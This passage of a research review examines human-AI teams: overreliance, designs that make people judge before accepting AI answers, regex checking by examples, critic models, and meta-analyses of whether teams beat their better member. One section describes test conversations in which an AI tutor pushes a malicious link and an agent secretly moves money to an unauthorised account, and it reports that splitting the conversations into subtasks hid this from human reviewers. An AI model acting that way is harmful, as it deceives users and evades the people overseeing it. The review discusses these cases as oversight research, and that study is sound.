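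To support the claim, Fok lists 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not make the answer easier to verify, and the team did not achieve synergy. In five, the explanations made verification easier and the team achieved synergy. In the other three, the explanations did not help with verification but the team still achieved synergy, as did teams that saw only recommendations and confidence scores. All 29 tasks fit the theory, but Fok classified the explanations after the results were known. Correct predictions about new experiments would be stronger evidence.

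The fact-checking study is a more independent test of the theory, and it supports only part of it. Evidence without a verdict helped raters, as Fok would predict, since a quotation from a reliable source can often settle a factual claim. But raters who saw reasoning and verdicts had the same kind of evidence, and they still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Being able to check was not enough when they could accept an answer they had been given. This fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people compare the effort of checking with the effort of agreeing. When the verdict is hidden, raters have to reach their own, and the easiest way to do that is to read the evidence.

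### Links and stated uncertainty

Most people who use a chatbot or an AI search tool see a finished answer, sometimes with links to sources. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of those links in an experiment with 308 participants, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance, varying whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included clickable sources.

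Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, but they increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did. Both made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

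A much larger experiment had less encouraging results. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults AI-generated answers from Google to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether more gun control would lead to less crime. References made participants trust the answers more, and broken or invented links increased trust as much as valid ones. References also made participants more willing to share the answers with a friend.

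The two experiments do not necessarily conflict, because they measured different things. Li and Aral measured how much people trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues measured whether people used it to answer a question correctly. A link can help people discover that an answer is wrong if they open it, but otherwise it only makes the answer look respectable. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on sources. Showing the quotation on the screen, as the fact-checking assistant did, removes the need to click, and automatically checking that the quotation is real protects against invented references. Neither step guarantees that the source is reliable or that the AI chose the most relevant passage.

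Li and Aral also tested uncertainty highlighting, which colours parts of an answer according to the model's confidence in them. Some answers had low-confidence passages marked in orange, and others also had high-confidence passages marked in green. Both kinds of highlighting lowered people's trust and their willingness to share the answers, though designers would expect green to raise trust. Perhaps any mention of confidence reminded people that the model could be wrong. The experiment did not measure whether highlighting made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

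Another option is to express uncertainty in words, as in "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues report that in earlier studies, some versions of highlighting and of such phrases helped people rely on a model appropriately and others did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that phrases may work better than numbers. Their interface combined a word with a number, such as "low (65%)", and did not prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw a verdict with its confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse than unaided raters, but the difference between the two aided groups may be due to chance.

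Confidence scores may be less useful to a person once a router has used them. In the experiments with nine displays, the raters never saw the most reliable verdicts, which are the ones a high score would have identified. Bansal and colleagues showed people the full range of cases, and the AI's answer and confidence together were enough for synergy. But no group saw the answer without the confidence score, so it is unclear how much the score contributed.

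## How to organise the checking task

Hiding the AI's verdict made fact-checkers reach their own. An interface can instead show the verdict but make people do some work before they can agree with it. The designs below differ in the work they require.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In the simplest procedure, the person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call designs like this cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for anything that makes people stop and reason at the moment of decision, such as a checklist. They tested this design and two others, one that showed the AI's suggestion only if people clicked a button and one that showed it after 30 seconds.

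The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants did. (The middle column is an estimate from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.)

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
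|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing (three designs together) | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced how often people copied its mistake from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing also made people less willing to accept good suggestions. On these figures, it gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses about 5 when it is right, so the two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time:

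0.21 × 19 ≈ 0.79 × 5

The break-even point is a rough estimate, since an error of a point or two in the averages would move it a long way. But the direction makes sense, because forcing should help more on the uncertain cases that a router sends to people than on a full set that the AI mostly gets right.

We can't tell from the experiment whether answering first is better than waiting or clicking, because the three designs did not differ significantly. Forcing did make people feel worse about the system. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), and they tended to do best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who said they enjoyed demanding thought, the rate of copying the AI's mistakes fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically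 significant.

Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long people took. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of diagnosis from medical images, asked participants whether the AI had helped them work faster. Those who answered before seeing its advice gave it an average rating of 2.5, compared with 4.2 from those who saw the advice immediately. The group that answered first also found the advice useful for fewer images (17% against 36%), although that difference could easily be due to chance.

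Experts may rely on AI too little. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who answer first make less use of AI advice even when the AI is more accurate than they are. They may want to defend the answer they have already committed to.

The procedure lets researchers record what the person thought before the AI influenced them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the same order for this reason, comparing first and final answers to measure reliance on the AI.

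### Choosing between two answers

Showing people two suggested answers might encourage more thought than showing one, because they have to compare the two instead of just saying yes or no. Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model wrote its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and people read both before giving their own answer.

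On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the AI's suggestions, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%). Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the others, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. People who rejected both suggestions were right in 28.9% of cases.

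Showing people two suggestions helps much less if three people vote on each answer. Voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% for unaided people, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% for people who saw two suggestions. A vote cancels out mistakes that people make independently, and people who have read the same suggestions probably make more of the same mistakes. When Xu and colleagues combined the assisted answers with confidence-based routing on the full test set, accuracy was 69.3%, the same as with unaided answers.

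Suggestions helped most when they gave people something specific to check. For example, someone who missed a detail in a long story can go back and look for it once a suggested answer mentions it. Suggestions did harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, which people could solve with care but could avoid working through by accepting a suggested answer. People also seemed to favour whichever suggestion came first. On some of the logic and science questions they got wrong, the second suggestion was correct.

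Two answers from one model always disagree, so readers can't treat the disagreement as a warning, though they might be able to if it came from a separate second opinion. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people judging the sentiment of texts could ask for a second opinion on the AI's recommendation. Among those who did, over-reliance seemed to fall without a rise in under-reliance, but only where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Perhaps people took disagreement more seriously when it was rare.

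### Splitting the question

A person who can't answer a hard question may still be able to answer part of it. In the same study, Xu and colleagues tested a procedure they call subtask delegation:

1. GPT-5-mini breaks the question into subtasks, answers each one and states its confidence.
2. The interface flags every subtask with confidence below 80%, and a person has to answer those. The person can also correct the others.
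3. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

On average, each question produced about nine subtasks, and people had to answer fewer than two of them. The table compares both kinds of help on the 122 questions, counting correct answers after a majority vote.

| Dataset | Questions | Unaided people | Two suggestions | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
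| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench (mostly puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting a question worked best when the answer depended on a chain of separate facts. For example, to find a politician who joined a council in the same year as some other event, a person can look up the event's date and then the list of members. Neither lookup requires knowing the final answer. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam were similar. One was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata, and splitting the question gave people something to search for.

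The gain on QuALITY is little evidence about the effect of human help, because the model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks on those questions and the final score was the same as the AI's alone. Having the model pick out the relevant passages was apparently enough to produce the gain.

On the deception datasets, the procedure got every question wrong. People were meant to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, a tutor discussing gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split this into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payments, but none about whether the agent was doing something it shouldn't. The model was confident about all 14, so people did not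 have to answer any. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to ask about the assistant's behaviour in each part of the conversation, but they have not tested this.

These failures account for much, but not all, of the poor total. Excluding the deception datasets, people who answered subtasks got 36 of 105 questions right and unaided people got 34. A drop from six to one on GPQA Diamond nearly cancelled the gains on lookups and stories. Many of the GPQA Diamond questions required someone to consider several technical constraints together. On some of them, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask but still reached the wrong answer, and the procedure had no step for catching the error.

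Each dataset has so few questions that a difference of two or three proves nothing. The complete failure on deception is more convincing because the subtasks show what went wrong.

### Judging examples instead of code

Splitting a question makes each judgment easier, but it is hard to know whether answering the parts still answers the original question. For some kinds of code, a program can ensure that it does. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that does this for regular expressions, the short patterns programmers use to test whether text has the right form. Regular expressions are notoriously hard to read, so asking a person to approve one is a poor check.

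Suppose a developer asks for a pattern that accepts dates written as day-month-year. Here are two candidates, where | means "or", \d means any digit, and the dots stand for the numbers in between:

- Pattern A: `(01|02|…|12)-(01|02|…|31)-\d\d\d\d`
- Pattern B: `(01|02|…|31)-(01|02|…|12)-\d\d\d\d`

Pattern A puts the month first, which is wrong. It is also equivalent to what GPT-5 produced when Prasad and colleagues gave it this request. Testing the patterns on 05-04-2026 would not reveal the mistake, because both accept it. PICK instead looks for text that one pattern accepts and the other rejects. If L(A) is the set of all texts that A accepts, it draws examples from the two differences:

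L(A) ∩ ¬L(B) and L(B) ∩ ¬L(A)

PICK might therefore ask about 12-25-2026, which only A accepts, and 25-12-2026, which only B accepts. The developer rejects the first and accepts the second. Both answers count against A, and PICK eliminates a pattern after two votes against it. B has one vote in its favour, from the example the developer accepted, so PICK selects B, the better pattern, without the developer having to read either one.

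The better pattern may still be wrong. B accepts 31-02-2026, which is not a real date, and in this example PICK stopped before checking that date with the developer. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the candidates share. Both patterns reject 5-4-2026, so PICK would not check whether the developer wanted to allow dates without leading zeros. A third candidate that accepted such dates would make that check possible. PICK therefore starts with about four candidates, which can come from different models, repeated samples or deliberate changes that imitate common human mistakes. Users can also add their own examples.

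Prasad and colleagues compared this procedure with choosing directly from a list of candidates, with 50 online participants in each group. For four regular expressions, an average of 40% of participants chose correctly from the list, while 70% reached the correct answer by judging examples with the patterns hidden. For three sets of rules about who may open or edit a file, the averages were 44% and 67%. The advantage was not statistically significant on every problem. Showing the patterns alongside the examples made no significant difference.

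In another problem about dates, all four candidates were wrong. Only 26% of the people who read the list rejected them all, compared with 66% of those who judged examples with the patterns hidden. Experience with regular expressions did little to prevent mistakes. None of the 13 people who used them regularly and chose from lists got both this problem and the other hard one right.

A third test used linear temporal logic, a notation for describing how a system may behave over time. Online workers who judged examples got 56% of the problems right, while people trained in the notation had scored about 44% in earlier studies. But the trained people had to write the formulas themselves, while the online workers only had to tell a correct formula from wrong ones. The online workers also did significantly better on only one of the three problems.

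PICK fails mainly by leaving people with no candidate. When one vote was enough to eliminate a candidate, many participants in early trials eliminated all of them, so the tool now requires two votes. In the study of access rules, people who judged examples were still two to four times as likely to end up with no candidate as people who read the list. That is inconvenient, but safer than choosing rules that looked right and allowed slightly too much or too little, which was the usual mistake among people who read the list.

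The researchers supplied clear descriptions and, in all but one problem, a correct candidate. In real use the request may be vague and every candidate may be wrong. The method also needs a language, such as regular expressions, in which a program can compute the differences between two candidates, and examples small enough to judge at a glance. Essays and medical diagnoses meet neither condition.

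### Criticism of the work under review

For longer work, a model can point out possible faults and leave the person to decide whether they are real. OpenAI's CriticGPT is the best-known early example. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Some of the training data came from contractors who inserted bugs into working code and then described them as if they had just found them.

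On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time. The model also found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This is another case of generate-and-filter, in which the model generated possible faults and the person filtered them.

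A criticism of the AI's answer has an advantage over an explanation defending it, because a reviewer who defers to it will tend to reject good work instead of accepting bad work, which in many settings is the less harmful mistake. But false alarms take time to investigate, and reviewers may assume the work is correct when an AI critic finds no errors, even though the AI reviewers in Song's experiment missed many.

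A later approach has the model ask questions instead of reporting faults. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. An AI showed them its plan and a draft that followed it. In three of the five tasks, the plan contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about what each step assumed. GPT-4o had written these questions in advance, listing possible assumptions along with a false one. A second group considered how changing a key step would affect the result, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

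Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental workload. Adding the second exercise did not help further and may have done harm. People who answered questions about assumptions were also slightly more likely than those given no questions to change their minds about whether the work was ready. Participants still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

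Every participant reviewed the same AI work, and nobody did the tasks unaided. The experiment therefore shows which questions made people better reviewers, but not whether reviewing AI work was better than writing without it. Each task also had a different kind of error, so the experiment can't establish which errors the questions help people find.

### Design rules and where they conflict

People should have to commit to their own judgment before they can accept the AI's work, at least where the AI is often wrong. Where it is usually right, this requirement wastes time and may lead them to reject good answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think for themselves only in the few cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision. The AI's confidence could help select those cases, but this would leave out its confident mistakes, where a sceptical reader would be most valuable.

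The judgment should also be small enough to make reliably, but dividing the work does not always help. Dates and file permissions became easier to check when people looked at one example at a time, while deception became impossible to see once the conversation was split up. Checking single examples worked for dates and file permissions because PICK can calculate which candidates each answer rules out. Without a guarantee of that kind, the validator should keep the original question and the whole work in view, even though this makes the task longer.

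A procedure also needs a realistic way to reject every option. People given two suggestions were free to write a third answer, but that meant solving the problem themselves, and most took a suggestion. PICK makes rejection much easier because people only have to recognise bad examples, but they will sometimes reject a good candidate too. For a rejection to matter, it must also stop the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the software.

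Designers can't rely on users' preferences to choose among these procedures. In both forcing experiments, the designs that people liked or found helpful were not the ones that made them better at catching mistakes. Outside an experiment, though, people who dislike a procedure may click through the questions or stop using the tool. Designers also can't assume that using every procedure at once will work best, since in the study by Ghosh and colleagues two exercises worked no better than one.

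## Do human-AI teams beat their better member?

In the cognitive forcing experiment, people with AI help chose the right ingredient more often than unaided people, but less often than the simulated AI did. To find out how typical this is, Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of the published experiments in 2024. In October 2026 they repeated the analysis for generative AI and used AI agents for most of the work.

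### Two meta-analyses

For the 2024 analysis, the researchers searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. To qualify, an experiment had to report scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria. They described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many used several displays or measures.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as percentage correct, size of error or rated quality. Hedges' g puts them on a common scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary:

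g ≈ (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation

(The full formula corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the result.) If teams average 80, unaided people average 75 and the standard deviation is 10, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the standard deviation were 5, the same five-point difference would give a g of 1, so a large g can reflect either a big improvement or little variation in people's performance.

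| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average gain over the unaided human (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Comparisons with the better member | 370 | 171 |
| Average margin over the better member (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

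If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. In both analyses, however, teams scored lower on average than their better member. The better member is whichever scored higher in the experiment, so luck inflates this baseline slightly. But if 50 people and an AI were equally good, luck would raise the baseline by only about 0.06 on average, which is too little to explain either deficit.

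The two 2026 samples differ in size because the update included experiments that never tested the AI alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested it alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these may differ systematically from the rest. The gain of 0.53 and the deficit of 0.35 therefore come from largely different experiments.

The gain over unaided people may also be somewhat exaggerated. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which would happen if researchers were less likely to publish small experiments with disappointing results. Neither showed a significant pattern of this kind for synergy.

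### Checking the automated review

For the update, AI agents started from 1,759 records and followed citations until they had 15,495. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts, which left 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra then read those it could obtain, accepted 420, and extracted their numbers.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. They also had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, check a random 30 at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The researchers attribute the full-text disagreements to the auditing model being unable to open the papers. The model found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

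That is encouraging, but 30 papers is a small sample. If one paper in ten contained an extraction error, a random 30 would include none about 4% of the time. The audit therefore makes an error rate well above 10% unlikely, provided the second model would have noticed the errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes. Better evidence is that the result closely resembles that of the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies.

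### What the averages conceal

Results varied widely between experiments. Researchers usually measure this with I², the percentage of variation that sampling error cannot explain. For teams' margin over their better member, I² was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026, so almost all the variation reflects real differences between tasks, people, AI systems and procedures.

The 2024 analysis also estimates the variance of the true effects at 1.19, which, unlike I², shows how widely they range. The standard deviation is about 1.1, nearly five times the average deficit. If the true effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, about 42% of them are above zero. The individual results fit this estimate, with the team beating its better member in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks.

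A manager who knows only that a proposal pairs people with AI should expect the team not to beat its better member, but without much confidence. Removing eight unusual experiments from the 2026 sample shrinks the average deficit from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remains statistically significant.

### Relative strength and type of task

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended most clearly on who was better alone. When people were better, the team beat them by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. If people followed the AI on a random selection of cases, the team would score between its two members, whichever was better. The losses are therefore unsurprising, but the gains need explaining. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, as in the bird and hotel-review experiments.

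The gain over the unaided human follows the opposite pattern. In 2024 it was 0.74 where the AI was stronger and 0.40 where people were stronger, and the update also shows larger gains where the AI was stronger. People therefore gain most from AI on tasks the AI would usually do better alone.

In the 2024 analysis, teams also seemed to do better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than on decision tasks, which ask people to choose an option or give a number. Teams scored 0.27 below their better member on decision tasks and 0.19 above on creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues thought creation might suit teamwork because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail. But the creation result was based on only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may have been no synergy.

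A simpler explanation is that creation tasks may have looked better mainly because the AI of that time was bad at them. In the same analysis, teams on creation tasks beat people alone by 0.52 and the AI alone by 1.07, so the AI was generally the weaker member. On decision tasks, teams beat people by 0.65 and the AI by only 0.22, so the AI was generally the stronger member. The researchers analysed one feature at a time, so they could not separate the two explanations.

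Generative AI has since caught up with people on creation tasks, and the two performed about equally well in the 2026 sample. If relative strength was the real cause of the earlier advantage, that advantage should have shrunk. In describing the new results, Vaccaro and colleagues no longer claim that creation tasks favour synergy. The earlier advantage now looks doubtful, though they do not report that it has disappeared.

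In the 2024 results, explanations had no significant effect on synergy or on gains over unaided people. In the 2026 results, they were associated with larger gains over unaided people, but the researchers report no such link with synergy. Explanations may have made people agree more often with a stronger AI, as in the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues questioned.

### A team that beat its better member

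*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the exceptions. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a product, earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. Demand came from real data. A standard algorithm recommended orders based on past demand, costs and the expected delivery time. In some versions, a language model received this recommendation and could override it. Each participant played the game three times, each time with a different division of authority.

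| Who decided the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.376 |
| Person, with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, with advice from both | 0.534 |

People who had both kinds of advice earned about 10% more than the best alternative. The "human alone" in this comparison already had the algorithm's help, so the experiment does not show how an unaided person would have done. But the language model did better on average than the human with the algorithm, and the team outperformed both.

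An average like this can arise even if no team beats its better member. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the people score 40 alone and the other half score 60. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the team average is 55. That is higher than the AI's score and the human average, which are both 50, but each team has only matched the score of its better member.

Baek and colleagues looked for individual gains by comparing different people playing the same game. Suppose 70% of people would score below some mark even if they could take the better of their own score and the AI's, but only 30% of those working with the AI score below it. Then at least 40% of people must do better with the AI than they or the AI would alone. The largest such gap at any mark gives a minimum for the share who benefit, which the researchers estimated at 60%, 30% and 36% for the three games.

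The 60% minimum is too large to dismiss as luck, but the other two are weak evidence. The 69 participants were spread over three games and three versions, so each group had only about 23 people. Because the method picks the largest gap, it could easily find one of 10 or 20 percentage points between groups that differed only by luck. The average individual gain was clearly above zero in only one of the three games.

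Participants' orders also give direct evidence of what people contributed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit and so ordered too little. The language model did not always detect this, and participants raised its orders. In another game, participants ordered fewer blazers in summer than the model recommended, and more as autumn approached. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model used the same kind of reasoning but made partly different mistakes. People and the model also performed almost equally well, which is when such differences are most useful.

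### A forecaster who added nothing

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied a much less equal pairing. They asked people and models to predict which of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most money. Everyone worked from the same 500-word summaries while fundraising was still open, so the final totals did not yet exist. The models compared every project with every other, 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30.

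The researchers measured how closely each ranking matched the final order. A perfect match scores 1 and a random ranking about 0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's scored 0.67, lower than Gemini's ranking alone.

Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings afterwards, so the investor never saw Gemini's reasoning or had a chance to correct it. Simple averaging also gives a weak forecaster too much influence. But a rough calculation suggests that better weights would not have helped much. If two forecasters' correlations with the outcome are a and b, and their correlation with each other is r, the correlation of their average with the outcome is

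(a + b) / √(2 + 2r)

For a = 0.74 and b = 0.45, a result of 0.67 implies that r is about 0.58. That is the top of the range the researchers report between the investors and the leading models. The weaker forecaster adds information only if

b > a × r

Here a × r is 0.43, just below the investor's score of 0.45. Even with ideal weights, the combination would still score about 0.74, because Gemini had also got right most of what the investor got right.

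Thirty projects is a small sample, and the difference between Gemini and the best investor was not quite significant (p = 0.063). The researchers also identified the best model and the best investor only after seeing the results. The ranking measure may undervalue the managers, whose top five picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. But some models reached 89%, so it is still not obvious that the managers would have added anything.

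People who can see an AI's answers do not necessarily perform as well as the AI alone. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recount a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, only slightly above the 74% scored by doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors may do more harm than all the others combined. A person who prevents those errors could be worth including even if the team's average accuracy is lower than the AI's.

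### Centaur chess

Chess provides a longer record for judging whether synergy lasts. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played an early centaur match, in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two amateurs running several ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers.

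Kasparov drew a famous lesson from this in 2010. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) quotes his claim that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs were skilled at running the programs, comparing their suggestions and deciding which lines to examine further.

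The claim was about the programs of its day, which still had weaknesses that a person could recognise. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any grandmaster. Under Campagner and colleagues' first condition, a person improves on the program only if they are right more than half the time when they overrule it. Hardly any player could now expect to do that in an ordinary game.

Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a permanent centaur competition, because its international federation lets players use programs and they have days to consider a move. Nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results whether people still contribute. They may do so by choosing which positions the program should study longest. Saghafian and Idan nonetheless present freestyle chess as the success that brought centaurs to wide attention, and proposals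 for "centaur evaluations", which would test people and AI together, still use the name.

Chess may be an unusually bad case for people, since the rules are fixed and a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself. Research on other tasks shows no such clear decline. In the 2024 analysis, the average margin over the better member rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues saw possible signs of progress, although the 2023 figure was not distinguishable from zero. The −0.35 in their update is lower, but it comes from different tasks and a different kind of AI, so it does not establish a decline.

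### Advice or division of labour

Supporters of human-AI teams can reply that these averages come mostly from experiments in which the AI gives advice and a person decides. Margondai and colleagues conclude that where the AI is stronger, people have repeatedly made decisions worse "unless the collaboration is deliberately designed". On this view, unstructured advice often failed in the experiments, but a planned division of labour might do better.

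The 2024 analysis included three experiments with such a plan:

- Physical therapists corrected particular features of an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists.
- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people.
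- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people writing without it.

The first two experiments achieved synergy even though the AI was the stronger member, a situation in which advice usually fails. Saghafian and Idan describe a similar result from work by Saghafian's laboratory and the Mayo Clinic on predicting which transplant patients would return to hospital. The best expert did much worse than the algorithm, but an algorithm that also used experts' intuition did better than both. In the third experiment, editing improved the AI's drafts, but they were still not as good as what people wrote from scratch. The average margin across the three experiments was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a substantial loss as well as a large gain.

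The 2026 update gives the reply some further support. Compared with their better member, teams did better in experiments that gave people and AI separate subtasks than in experiments with no division of labour (p = 0.031). That does not mean the teams achieved synergy, since a smaller deficit would also count as better. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of features they tested. They call the analysis exploratory and want controlled experiments to follow.

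Baek and colleagues compared a planned division of work with plain advice, and plain advice did better. When the person set the strategy and the model gave the individual orders, the team did no better than the model alone. They note that a stronger model, or a better way of turning guidance into orders, might change this. Planned divisions have had mixed results elsewhere. Routing by confidence raised accuracy in the DeepMind study, while splitting questions into subtasks made deception impossible to detect.

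Also, no evidence can refute the reply if every failure is blamed on design. A fair test would set the division of labour in advance and compare the team with the AI alone on new cases.

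## The limits of human review capacity

The experiments so far gave each person a fixed set of cases and time to judge them, but at work the number of cases depends on how fast the generator runs. Raters in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues judged about 25 sentences an hour, so one rater would need nearly two working weeks to judge each of the 1,918 sentences once. A model can write that many sentences in minutes. An organisation that produces more than its reviewers can check can hire more reviewers, let work wait, check less of it, or check it less carefully.

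### What a partial check is worth

Suppose a document has 40 claims and a reviewer has time to check eight, chosen at random. If one claim is wrong, the reviewer misses it 80% of the time, and the document passes. Suppose also that half of all documents are clean and the other half have one wrong claim. Out of 100 documents, all 50 clean ones pass and so do 40 of the flawed ones. A document that passes therefore has a 56% chance (50/90) of being clean, only slightly better than the 50% before review.

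Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the general formula. If a flawed document has n claims, f of them wrong, and the reviewer checks b, then

P(flawed document passes) = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. The table applies it to documents with two wrong claims, again assuming that half of all documents are clean. The middle columns are for a reviewer who checks five claims.

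| Claims in the document | Flawed document passes | Confidence after a pass | Checks needed for 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

As documents grow from 10 claims to 80, the share of all documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%. A manager who watched only the pass rate would think quality had improved.

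Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on sets of claims with known labels, and the results matched it closely. But their simulated reviewer never misjudged a claim, so the experiment mainly confirms the arithmetic. The model also favors long documents by assuming that half of them are clean at any length. If each claim had an independent 1.7% chance of being wrong, about half of 40-claim documents would be clean, but only about a quarter of 80-claim documents.

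Sampling works much better when errors are common. If a fifth of the claims in every flawed document are wrong, confidence that a document is error-free after five clean checks falls only from 82% to 76% as documents grow from 10 claims to 80. A small sample can therefore expose a document with many errors, but it will usually miss a single error in an otherwise accurate one, and better models produce more documents of the second kind.

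### Why skipping the check can pay

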